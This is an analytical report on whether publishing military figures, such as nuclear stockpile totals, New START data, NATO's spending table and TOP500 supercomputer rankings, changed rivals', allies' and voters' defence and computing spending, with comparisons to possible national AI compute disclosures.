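The American stockpile fell by a quarter between September 2009 and September 2017, from 5,113 warheads to 3,822. Much of this reduction was already policy, since cuts announced by 2007 were meant to bring the total to about 4,600 by 2012, though it did not fall below that level until 2015. The Federation attributes the largest reductions since 2007 to presidential guidance, strategy and modernisation programmes.

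The falling warhead count was a poor measure of American nuclear effort, because spending was going up. In the same month as the first release, the administration planned to invest $180 billion over ten years in delivery systems and the factories and laboratories that maintain warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels*. That autumn it added about $4 billion while seeking Republican votes to ratify New START. The treaty explains the timing far better than the stockpile figure does. Officials also argued that better factories would let the United States keep fewer spare warheads, so the new money was partly meant to make a smaller stockpile possible.

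Russian leaders resolved to rearm before the American release, after their army performed poorly in Georgia in 2008. They approved a ten-year armaments programme of roughly 20 trillion rubles at the end of 2010, so it could look like a response to the release, but most of the money was for conventional forces. The modernisation of Russia's missiles had begun before the war in Georgia.

Britain decided to cut its nuclear stockpile soon after disclosing its size. The defence review of October 2010 concluded that a smaller nuclear force would still be credible, as ministers recalled in Hansard's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2015), and the government planned to lower the ceiling to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. But the new coalition had promised before Hague's statement to examine whether its nuclear submarines gave value for money, and it was cutting almost every budget. The change of government probably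 led to both the disclosure and the reduction.

Britain may never have carried out its planned reduction. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) concludes that the stockpile stayed at about 225 warheads. The new ceiling of 260 was 44 percent above the level in the published plan but 16 percent above what Britain probably held, so a rival that had believed the plan would have overestimated the change. Declared ceilings and targets are easy to mistake for holdings, and the same confusion would arise if states declared the AI compute they intended to build.

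British ministers cited Russia to explain the increase. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, pointed to Russian investment in missile defence and new offensive weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. When Macron gave his reasons in 2026, he also listed rivals' defences first, then the emergence of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and proliferation. He denied wanting to join an arms race and said France did not need an arsenal as large as its opponents'.

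Neither France nor Britain appears to have been responding to the warhead totals that the United States published, or to the unpublished totals of Russia and China. That is consistent with a force designed to do unacceptable damage to any attacker. Suppose a country wants 100 warheads to reach their targets. If the enemy's defences stop 10% of them, it must launch about 111, and if they stop 40%, it must launch about 167. The enemy's warhead total matters only if those warheads could destroy the country's weapons before launch, which is difficult when the weapons are on submarines at sea.

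Governments may have imitated each other's disclosure policy more than they reacted to the numbers. Britain declared its stockpile ceiling three weeks after the American release. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* argues that the American refusals that began in 2019 made it easier for Britain to justify publishing less. This explanation fits France's later decision to publish less less well, because the United States had released its figures twice since the British decision.

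### What the treaties made the two sides exchange

The American and Soviet governments also shared data under arms control treaties, starting with delivery vehicles (missiles, submarines and bombers). Each side could count these by satellite, but not the warheads stored in bunkers.

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, and the negotiators worked largely from American figures for both sides. For SALT II, signed in 1979, the Soviet Union supplied its own figures. The agreed data listed 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,283 for the United States. American intelligence agencies learned little from the Soviet total because they could already count those launchers and bombers, but the agreed figure gave both governments a baseline for arguing about violations.

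START, signed in 1991, required much more disclosure. The two sides exchanged technical details and the locations of their systems, updated the data every six months and admitted inspectors. The treaty still did not count actual warheads. An attribution rule assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so a missile assigned ten counted as ten even if it carried six. New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads loaded on deployed missiles but treated each deployed bomber as carrying one. It did not cover warheads in storage. The United States could therefore have 5,113 warheads in its stockpile while negotiating a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and the Pentagon official who briefed reporters in 2010 could say that the Russians had not received the stockpile total before.

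Each side used the data to decide where to send inspectors, who checked the declaration against what they found. Military planners also used it. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told Congress in 2010 that without the New START treaty the United States would know less about Russian forces and have to plan for the worst case, at greater cost. He was arguing for ratification, and the saving he described is hard to check because no budget shows what the United States would have spent without the treaty.

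A rise in the Russian figures gives some indirect evidence. The State Department published American and Russian totals twice a year. Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,400 in September 2013 to 1,512 in March 2014 and 1,796 in September 2016. This was a 28 percent increase over three years, and it took the total well above the eventual limit. Over the same period, the United States reduced its total from 1,688 to 1,585 and then to 1,367. The March 2014 figures come from a release reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

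In most of the earlier cases, a 28 percent increase in a rival's forces would have been grounds for alarm. Some American commentators were alarmed, but the government kept cutting. It knew that Russia was replacing old missiles with new ones, that the limit of 1,550 would not apply until February 2018, and that inspectors could check compliance then. Russia came in under the limit with 1,444. The data alone might not have produced this calm. Because the two sides had agreed on a limit and a date, American planners could predict the next few years better than the British could from the German declaration of 1909. They also had thousands of warheads in reserve in case Russia broke out of the treaty.

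The data exchange under New START broke down before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and by that summer both sides had stopped sharing data. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 with no successor in sight, according to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* (2026). Since then the public has had to rely on estimates of both countries' deployed forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The treaty's expiry cannot have caused that increase, which came before it. Governments had also settled most of their 2026 budgets before the treaty ended. Any effect of its expiry on spending will be hard to separate from the effects of the previous three years, when the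 limits remained but the data exchange had stopped.

### China, which declares nothing

The closest China has come to declaring the size of its nuclear stockpile is a 2004 foreign ministry statement that China had the smallest arsenal of the nuclear-weapon states. In 2007 Britain's defence secretary said the same of Britain. Both statements can be true only if the order changed between 2004 and 2007 or the two governments were counting different things.

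Chinese officials say that a country's intentions matter more than its numbers, and that China's are clear because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. They add that the United States and Russia, with far larger arsenals, should cut theirs before asking more of others. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, has given a more practical reason for secrecy. An enemy that doesn't know how many weapons a small force has, or where they are, can't be confident of destroying them all in a surprise attack. Baliga and Sjöström argue similarly that doubt can partly substitute for weapons. Li's argument was more persuasive when China had a couple of hundred warheads than it is now that China has hundreds of silos that satellites can photograph.

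Secrecy left room for high estimates. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, suggested from a study of China's military tunnels that the country might have as many as 3,000 warheads. Congress responded by ordering a report on the tunnels. But General Robert Kehler, who had succeeded Chilton and was responsible for planning against China's arsenal, said publicly in 2012 that he still believed the total was several hundred. The United States did not increase its number of warheads afterwards.

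The official estimates then began to rise. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on China's armed forces gave these figures:

| Report | Current Chinese warheads | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | at least double within ten years |
| 2021 | no new total | up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | more than 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | more than 500 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
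| 2024 | more than 600 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s | more than 1,000 by 2030 |

In 2020, the Pentagon's estimate of Chinese warheads was in the low 200s, while independent researchers estimated about 320, although the two counts may have covered different categories. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon acknowledged that production had slowed but kept its forecast for 2030.

Officials and politicians soon used these numbers in arguments about spending. While defending the replacement of America's ageing land-based missiles in April 2021, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that China's stockpile would at least double in a decade. Congress also passed a law requiring his command to report if China overtook the United States in any of several categories. In January 2023 the command reported that China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles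 than the United States. The count included silos that might be empty, and the United States still had several times as many warheads. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and other Republicans nevertheless cited the notice as a reason to increase American capabilities.

In October 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress used the forecasts to recommend a larger or differently composed nuclear force that could deter Russia and China at once. By January 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2025), the American debate had shifted towards ways of enlarging the arsenal. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) charts American, Russian, Chinese and North Korean weapons from 2010 to 2034 in a chapter that argues for keeping land-based missiles. In the 1980s the foundation had used the Soviet figures to support its case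 for a larger defence budget.

It is less clear how much the estimates of China's arsenal changed American spending. The Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over 2025–2034, up from $756 billion for 2023–2032. Most of the programmes included date from plans made in 2010 or soon after, when nobody expected a Chinese build-up on this scale. The estimated cost of the new land-based missile, Sentinel, rose from about $78 billion to $141 billion between 2020 and 2024, mainly because its silos and command network proved more expensive than planned, not because of China's warheads. Supporters did cite those warheads to defend the programme when it ran over budget.

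A nuclear cruise missile for submarines is the most likely example of a programme that the Pentagon's estimates of China's stockpile helped to save. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, but Congress funded it anyway, citing China as one reason. However, the first Trump administration had proposed the missile in 2018, before those estimates began to rise, as an answer to Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

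A Chinese declaration of about 600 warheads would probably have changed little in the American debate over building more nuclear weapons, since it would have confirmed the Pentagon's own figure. The case for more weapons depended on what China might have in 2030 or 2035, when new American submarines and missiles would be entering service. To weaken that case, China would have had to say where its build-up would stop and let others verify it.

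## How allies and voters respond to published military figures

US allies see the same military figures that rivals study for signs of danger, and an ally that feels well protected has less reason to spend on its own defence. Voters may also want more or less defence spending once they learn how much their own government or another country's spends.

### Why an ally's strength can replace one's own

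*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the standard account of free-riding. Suppose a country wants 100 units of defence against an enemy it shares with a larger partner. If it believes the partner holds 80, it adds 20. If the partner reveals that it holds 90, the country adds only 10. The partner's forces count in full because deterrence is a public good, meaning that a force able to deter an attack on one member also protects the others, whether or not they paid for it.

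Ten free units are also like extra income, some of which the country may spend on defence. If it spends 30 percent of the gain on defence, it wants 103 units in total and adds 13 itself. If it spends the whole gain on defence, it still adds 20. Olson and Zeckhauser thought governments come close to this in all-out war or when they are exceptionally insecure. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it a much stronger ally.

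Disclosure can encourage free-riding even if the partner's forces don't change. A cautious ally may count on only the lowest figure it thinks plausible. If it wants a combined total of 100 units and believes the partner has between 60 and 100, it adds 40 of its own. If the partner then credibly discloses that it has 80, the ally needs to add only 20.

The ally reacts less if it doubts that the partner would fight. If it wants 100 units in total and counts on only half of the partner's 80, it adds 60, and learning that the partner has 90 lowers this only to 55. A disclosure that increases the doubt makes the ally add more. If the partner announces 90 units but shows that most of them are committed to another continent, the ally might count on only 30 and add 70. An ally that fully trusts its partner would also spend more if the announcement showed that the common enemy was stronger than it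 had thought. If it now wanted 130 units in total, it would add 40 to the partner's 90.

DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, examined how doubt about American support affects military spending, using data on countries other than the major powers from 1960 to 2010. They combined American troop deployments, joint exercises, leaders' visits, arms transfers and similar gestures into one measure of support. Where this support was weak, a defence pact with the United States made almost no difference to a country's military spending. Where support was at the 90th percentile, a pact was associated with spending that was lower by about 0.9 percent of GDP. The result was almost the same without the NATO members, and the rivals of well-supported allies also spent less. The true effect may be larger, because the United States tends to reassure countries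 that are in danger, and danger raises military spending.

A published total of American forces doesn't give an ally comparable evidence that the United States is committed to defending it, and a total of American compute wouldn't either. Compute also fits the public-good model less well than deterrence does, because the United States can cut one ally off from its data centres without cutting off the rest. This gives each ally a reason to keep some compute of its own. The model would apply better if allies thought of American AI mainly as part of the military power that protects them.

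### Free-riding in NATO's budgets

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory's prediction that larger countries spend a larger share of their income on defence, using the 14 NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between national income and the defence share was 0.49, which was statistically significant. This result depends heavily on the United States, which ranked first on both measures. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.36, which is not significant for 13 countries.

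In *Free-riding in alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) object that a superpower with troops all over the world would outspend Denmark even if NATO did not exist. The pattern also faded, and they cite a calculation by Sandler and Forbes that put the correlation at only 0.10 in 1975.

Plümper and Neumayer therefore studied growth in spending instead of its level. For each of 12 allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how the growth of its budget responded to American growth, and how it responded to Soviet growth in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American. They called an ally a free-rider if the two responses added up to less than 1. These are some of their estimates, in percentage points of growth for each point of American or Soviet growth:

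| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Every ally except Portugal counts as a free-rider, although one robustness check left West Germany's status in doubt. Portugal was a dictatorship for most of the period and was fighting colonial wars. Contrary to the theory, smaller allies did not free-ride more than larger ones. Distance from the enemy mattered more than size, and allies that bordered the Warsaw Pact or lay within 150 miles of it by sea tended to respond more strongly.

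This definition makes the theory easier to confirm, because it also counts a country that ignored both superpowers for its own reasons. Britain, for example, was giving up its bases east of Suez during these years, which would have held down its budget whatever the Soviet Union or the United States did. A stricter test is whether growth in an ally's military spending fell when growth in American spending rose. It clearly did in only four of the 12 countries: the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey. The estimates suggest that news of Soviet spending would have affected the budgets of West Germany, Norway and Denmark more than news of American spending. But the estimates use spending figures that scholars recorded later, which may differ from those that ministers had at the time.

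Most later studies also find free-riding. *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015* (George and Sandler, 2018) found it over the whole period and in the post-Cold War years alone. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) found it strongest in spending on equipment and weaker in spending on personnel.

Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, seem to have been the first to measure fully how much an ally cuts its defense spending when the others raise theirs. They used data on 27 allies from 1975 to 2021 and accounted for the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the last. They found that when all the other allies raise their spending by 1 percent, an ally cuts its own by about 0.016 percent in the same year and by a cumulative 0.21 to 0.31 percent over 15 years.

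These estimated effects are far smaller than the simple model implies. In the example, a partner raised its strength by 12.5 percent, from 80 to 90 units, and the ally halved its contribution. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's estimates imply that the same rise by an ally's partners would lower the ally's budget by about 0.2 percent at first and by 3 or 4 percent over 15 years. A finance minister could easily miss that change among the effects of recessions and elections.

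Outside NATO, the evidence for the public goods theory of alliances is even weaker. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little sign that members with a small share of the alliance's combined GDP free-rode. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending* reports little consensus on whether alliances affect military spending overall, though some researchers find more free-riding when the protector is a democracy.

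### NATO's table and the 2 percent line

Every year NATO publishes each member's defence spending, both in total and as a share of GDP. Since 2014 it has used these figures to press governments near the bottom of the ranking. Allies can also see from the figures what their partners spend, which in Olson and Zeckhauser's model could lead some of them to spend less.

NATO's target of spending at least 2 percent of GDP on defence predates the pledge that made it famous. SIPRI traces it to 2002, when members discussed it as a non-binding aim, which they restated at a summit in Riga in 2006. NATO was already publishing national spending figures, yet defence spending as a share of GDP kept falling in most of Europe. Publishing the figures and agreeing on a target were evidently not enough to raise budgets.

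At the Wales summit in September 2014, NATO members promised to aim to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence within a decade (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). NATO's *Defence spending sustaining the effort in the long term* (2023) says that European members and Canada invested an extra $350 billion as a result of the pledge, with eight consecutive years of increases. But Russia had annexed Crimea six months before the summit, and SIPRI describes the pledge as a product of the changed threat and American pressure. The $350 billion measures the rise in spending after 2014 without isolating the pledge's effect.

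The threat from Russia seems to explain the increases better than the table and the pledge, which should have had some effect on every country below the line. Between 2014 and 2018, Latvia and Lithuania roughly doubled their spending from a little under 1 percent of GDP to about 2 percent, while Belgium and Spain hardly moved, even though all four had made the same promise and appeared in the same table. The Baltic states border Russia, and they responded much as West Germany and Norway had during the Cold War. Only 11 members were at 2 percent in 2023. The number reached 23 in the estimates for 2024, according to BISI's *From Wales to The Hague*, more than two years after Russia invaded the whole of Ukraine.

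The countries that reached the target last provide better evidence that it had an effect. BISI names Canada, Italy, Belgium and Spain as members that were still below the target 11 years after the pledge. NATO's estimates for 2025 put all four between 2.00 and 2.01 percent. Four governments would be unlikely to arrive at nearly the same figure if each had relied on its own judgment of the Russian threat. The target probably determined how far they raised spending, although the war and President Trump's threats not to defend allies who paid too little may explain why they raised it at all.

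A government can also reach a published spending target without buying more defence. Canada, for example, moved its coast guard into the defence ministry. A country that spends 1.8 percent of its GDP on defence will also reach 2 percent if its economy shrinks by a tenth and the budget stays the same. A ranking of countries by AI compute would encourage similar tactics, such as counting university machines or chips that a ministry rents.

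The published table of allied spending may influence allies more than the speeches that accompany it. *Transatlantic Shakedown* (Becker, Kreps and colleagues, 2024) compared American presidents' statements about allied spending with what the allies then spent. It concluded that negative language was at best ineffective and might harm burden-sharing in the long run. Economic growth and unemployment predicted contributions better. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found that small allies free-rode less than expected between 2009 and 2019 because they benefited from contributing.

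At The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies set a new target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for related spending such as infrastructure. They also agreed to submit annual plans for reaching it, so members now disclose what they intend to spend as well as what they have spent. Spain secured an exemption, and Trump said the rule should not apply to the United States, whose spending BISI puts at 3.4 percent.

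It is too early to tell what effect the Hague target has had, and some of the largest decisions came before it. In March 2025, the German parties negotiating a coalition agreed to exempt defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from the constitutional limit on borrowing, as TU Darmstadt's *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures* describes. That removed the main legal obstacle to German rearmament three months before the summit. German leaders may have had in mind Trump's demand for 5 percent, which he had been making since January.

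### Publishing the enemy's forces

In the early 1980s, the United States and NATO tried to raise allied defence efforts by publishing figures on Warsaw Pact forces. *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated Pentagon booklet, first appeared in September 1981. It grew out of a classified briefing to NATO defence ministers, several of whom wanted a version they could show the public at home. When Defence Secretary Weinberger released it, he warned of more than 180 Soviet divisions and of factories producing tanks in large numbers. Moscow responded in 1982 with its own booklet on American forces, and the Pentagon issued new editions almost every year for the rest of the decade.

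The booklet did not cause Reagan's build-up, since he had sent his plans to Congress six months earlier. The allies had pledged in 1978 to increase military spending by 3 percent a year after inflation, so that is the natural baseline for them. If the booklet had persuaded them, spending should have grown faster after 1981. By most counts, combined spending by the European members and Canada grew by between 2 and 3 percent a year at the start of the decade and by less in the middle of it. These totals show no sign of a new effort, although Western Europe was in recession in the early 1980s and budgets might have grown even more slowly without the publicity.

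In 1984 Senator Sam Nunn proposed withdrawing up to 90,000 American troops from Europe unless the allies met the 3 percent target or improved their ammunition stocks and airfields. He evidently did not think that more information about Soviet tanks would be enough to persuade them. The Senate rejected the plan by 55 votes to 41.

Budgets were only part of what Washington wanted. NATO had decided in 1979 to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and governments needed public support for them. Less than two weeks after the first edition of *Soviet Military Power* appeared, well over 200,000 people demonstrated against the missiles in Bonn. The missiles arrived on schedule in late 1983, after voters in West Germany and Britain had re-elected governments that supported the deployment, though many other issues also influenced those elections.

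NATO's first comparison of its forces with the Warsaw Pact's, in 1982, credited the Pact with about 42,500 tanks against NATO's 13,000. NATO's total was incomplete because it left out the forces of France, which took no part in the exercise. An ally could read the result as a reason to buy tanks or as proof that it could never buy enough. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute that published its own annual count, judged throughout these years that an attack would still be highly risky for either side.

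The Warsaw Pact finally published its own count in January 1989, two months after NATO had issued a new one:

| Source of the figures | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 59,470 | 30,690 |

The Pact declared 15 percent more tanks of its own than NATO had estimated, and it counted almost twice as many NATO tanks as NATO did. Much of the difference came from what each side counted as a tank and whether it included vehicles in storage. Western budgets did not rise in response to the higher figure for the Pact, though on a simple view of disclosure it should have alarmed the West. Gorbachev had announced large troop cuts the month before the declaration, and talks on limiting conventional forces opened that March. The dispute over definitions went to the negotiators and was not used to argue for more tanks.

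### What voters do with the figures

A published figure could affect the budget through voters, since Hartley and Russett found that American military spending followed public opinion. Christopher Wlezien, an American political scientist, showed in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that opinion responded in turn. Support for higher defence spending fell after Congress had voted more money, and rose as Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union grew. People do not need to know the exact budget to respond this way, as long as they learn from the news roughly which way it is moving.

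The early 1980s fit his account well. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, more than half of respondents in 1980 said the country was spending too little on defence. By 1982, fewer than a third did. *Soviet Military Power* came out between the two surveys, so publicity about Soviet forces did not sustain support for more spending once the American budget was visibly growing.

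People shown detailed military spending figures in surveys have sometimes favoured cuts. In 2012 the Program for Public Consultation, a research group linked to the University of Maryland, showed Americans their defence budget in several ways, including next to the budgets of allies and potential enemies, and gave them arguments for and against cuts. Respondents then cut an average of about $103 billion from a budget of $562 billion. The survey can't isolate the effect of the comparison with other countries, because respondents also read the arguments and saw how defence compared with other federal spending. They also didn't have to live with the consequences of their choices, as a legislator would.

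Experiments that change only one figure, such as a rival's spending, seem to be rare. Researchers know more about the effects of raising doubts about an ally's protection. In a recent experiment, Europeans who read that the United States might not defend an ally became marginally more willing to see their own countries carry more of NATO's burden. The alliance model predicts a shift in this direction when an ally doubts its protection. The participants also became angrier at the United States and trusted it less.

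German surveys from 2021 and 2022 suggest that perceived danger affects public support for defending allies more than the chance to leave the work to other countries does. Germans were reluctant to defend NATO's eastern members before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but a majority supported doing so afterwards. Support was highest among those who saw Russia as a threat, and it was unrelated to wanting other countries to carry the burden.

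## Supercomputer rankings and public funding for computing

Since 1993 a small group of computer scientists has published the TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, every June and November. It is the longest public record of national computing strength and the closest precedent for a published compute total. Officials and legislators have often cited it when asking for funding. Comparing budgets before and after a foreign machine took first place gives some indication of whether the ranking affected spending.

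### What the TOP500 measures

The compilers of the TOP500 list rank each machine by its speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic operations, according to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, so ten million equations take about 667 billion billion. A machine that finishes in 303 seconds runs at 2.2 exaflops, or 2.2 billion billion operations per second. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, has roughly this score. It took first place in June 2026 and still held it in November.

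Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 16 digits, while AI systems mostly use faster, less precise arithmetic. The choice of test can change which machine ranks higher. LineShine beat the American machine El Capitan on Linpack, 2.198 exaflops to 1.809. On a test that allows less precise arithmetic, El Capitan led with 16.7 exaflops and LineShine came fourth with 7.92, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

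Entry to the TOP500 list is voluntary, and owners submit their own results, which the compilers reserve the right to check. The compilers disqualify any machine built mainly to rank high, as TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* explains. Intelligence agencies keep their classified machines off the list, and The Next Platform (2025) reports that a leading American academic centre, at the University of Illinois, refuses to take part. Liu (2026), in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, writes that companies such as xAI and Google do not enter many of their most powerful AI systems. In The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, an American researcher says LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their systems.

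A national total compiled from the TOP500 would be badly wrong. China had 202 machines on the list in 2017 and the United States had 143, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. In November 2026 China had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). China's count fell because it had mostly stopped reporting its supercomputers.

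### The Earth Simulator

In the spring of 2002 Japan announced that its Earth Simulator, which NEC had built to model the climate and earthquakes, was almost five times as fast as the American record holder. The Japanese government had spent $350 million to $400 million on it over five years, according to the Taipei Times (2002).

The head of the Office of Science at the US Department of Energy quickly asked for advice on how to respond. His advisory committee on computing, ASCAC (2002), held an emergency meeting in mid-May and on 31 May asked for about $150 million a year in extra funding. The June edition of the TOP500 had not yet come out, so the committee was reacting to the announced speed, not the ranking. It said the Earth Simulator was "not a surprise", but that its performance on real scientific work had surprised even its first Japanese users. Typical scientific programs could use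 30 to 50 percent of the machine's power, compared with 5 to 10 percent on American machines, according to the House Committee on Science's *Supercomputing* (2003). This difference was the most useful new information, but the ranking leaves it out because Linpack scores do not show it.

American officials had also wanted more computing before the Japanese announcement, and the Earth Simulator gave them a better argument for it. The DOE Office of Science's *Reasserting US leadership in scientific computation* used the Earth Simulator to argue for new machines, but it acknowledged that the office had long been able to meet only a third of its own needs. Congress had noticed the lack of a national supercomputing policy in 2001, according to Government Executive's *Scientists seek revamped federal supercomputing effort* (2002).

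For the 2004 fiscal year, the administration requested about $173.5 million for the office's computing programme, only $6 million more than the year before. In July 2003 a House subcommittee raised this to $213.5 million. Eight days later the House Committee on Science held a hearing on whether the United States was losing its lead, and its briefing paper discussed the Earth Simulator and the TOP500. The extra $40 million is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a foreign machine influenced funding, although the briefing paper does not give the subcommittee's reasons. The increase was about a quarter of what the advisers had wanted, and small compared with the $846.5 million that 11 federal agencies had requested for high-end computing in 2003.

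The full increase the advisers proposed would have raised the 2003 budget to about $317 million. The programme still had only $275.7 million in 2007 and received $351.2 million in 2008, according to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*.

The Earth Simulator may have influenced what the US government bought more than how much it spent. It cast doubt on the American habit of building supercomputers from commercial parts, and the administration's 2004 request included a new programme on computer designs. The government could also have caught up by buying Japanese machines, but Congress had blocked such a purchase in 1996 to protect American manufacturers.

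In November 2004 the American machine BlueGene/L reached 70.72 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), almost double the 35.86 of Japan's Earth Simulator (Government Executive, *Agencies in race to smash supercomputing records*, 2004). Later that month Congress passed a law authorising $165 million over three years to develop the world's fastest supercomputers, though it still had to appropriate the money (Mark, *Congress OKs Funding U.S. Supercomputers*, 2004). Supporters had begun work on the law while Japan was ahead, but Congress passed it after the United States had regained the lead.

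BlueGene/L looks like a response to the Earth Simulator, and Route Fifty's *High-end system buys boost labs* (2003) presented its purchase that way. But IBM and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had announced the project four months before the Earth Simulator began running. They signed the contract afterwards, so the Japanese machine could have affected its size or timing. The same problem arises with most of the American machines that regained first place:

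| Foreign machine that took the lead | Next American leader | American project announced |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, June 2002 | BlueGene/L, November 2004 | November 2001 |
| Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | Sequoia, June 2012 | February 2009 |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | Summit, June 2018 | November 2014 |
| Fugaku, June 2020 | Frontier, May 2022 | May 2019 |

Only Summit was announced after the United States had lost the lead. Large supercomputers take years to plan and build, so a new American machine that appears soon after a foreign success usually results from a decision made before that success.

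### Tianhe-1A, TaihuLight and the exascale programme

China first topped the supercomputer rankings in November 2010, with Tianhe-1A. President Obama mentioned this in his State of the Union address two months later and called for a response like the one to Sputnik, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *A Calculating Win for China's New Supercomputer* reports.

In December 2010, however, President Obama's own science advisers warned that a race for first place could be costly and divert money from research. They wrote that concentrating on raw speed was "probably not in our national interest", according to dcblogs in *White House Warns of Supercomputer Arms Race*. They did not want the United States to fall far behind on tests with practical value, but they asked for better measures than the TOP500.

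The Department of Energy was already planning an exascale computer, with a speed of at least one exaflop, and its laboratories had held public meetings on the idea in 2007. In February 2011, in its first budget request after Tianhe-1A, the administration asked for about $126 million for exascale work. It wanted to raise the Office of Science's computing budget from about $422 million to $466 million. Congress approved about $441 million, less than half of the requested increase. Tianhe-1A may have influenced the address and the request, but Congress was trying to reduce the deficit and was not alarmed enough to make an exception.

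Computerwoche's *U.S. building next wave of supercomputers* describes the Earth Simulator as a one-off, whereas China had begun a sustained effort to build leading machines and the technology inside them. That difference might have justified a stronger response to Tianhe-1A, because a planner concerned about a rival's future strength should have worried more about that machine, even though its lead was much smaller.

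In June 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place with a score nearly three times that of the next machine. It used Chinese processors. A year earlier, the United States had stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2. American intelligence may have known about Sunway TaihuLight beforehand, but the machine's processors surprised many outside specialists.

TaihuLight could not have started the American exascale programme, because Obama made an exascale machine a national goal by executive order in July 2015, before TaihuLight appeared. Tianhe-2 might have contributed to that order. It had led the supercomputer rankings for two years by then, and in January 2015 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology had held a hearing titled *Supercomputing and American Technology Leadership*.

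TaihuLight is more likely to have sped up the US exascale programme. In September 2016 the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy brought together specialists to discuss China's progress, and their report warned that the United States could lose its lead. By the end of the year, the exascale project had moved the target date for its first machine from 2023 to 2021.

Funding rose after a delay. Before TaihuLight appeared, the administration had requested about $663 million for the Office of Science's computing programme for 2017, and Congress approved about $647 million. For 2018, the new Trump administration requested $722 million and Congress approved $810 million, 25 percent more than the year before. But Congress had just relaxed its limits on federal spending and raised the Office of Science's whole budget by 16 percent, so the extra increase for computing was modest. Chinese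 competition was one reason for that extra increase, along with nuclear weapons research and the need to replace ageing machines.

### Japan asks why it must be first

In Japan, the goal of topping the ranking became an argument against funding a supercomputer. In November 2009, a new government held public hearings to find savings in ministry budgets. One of the projects reviewed was the machine later called K, which the science ministry wanted to be the world's fastest. Renho, a member of parliament on the reviewing panel, asked what would be wrong with being second.

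The panel recommended an effective freeze on the supercomputer project, along with cuts to other large scientific projects. Yukio Edano, who chaired the hearings, said afterwards that the ministry had failed to explain what the computer could achieve, and that he would not mind restoring the money if someone could explain it convincingly. NEC and Hitachi had withdrawn from the project that May, which gave the reviewers another reason for doubt.

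Scientists, including several Nobel laureates, protested. A ministry official quoted in Physics Today's *Cuts to science budget moderated in Japan* called the process "very brutal, not very scientific". Others warned that cuts would drive more researchers abroad, according to the International Business Times' *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era*. In December the government granted about ¥23 billion of the roughly ¥27 billion requested. K took first place in June 2011 and lost it to Sequoia a year later.

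The prospect of first place in the supercomputer rankings did not prevent the project from losing about 15 percent of its requested budget for that year. The government restored most of the money after scientists argued for the machine's uses. Finance ministries elsewhere might also question whether a higher position in a ranking of AI compute justifies the spending.

### China stops reporting

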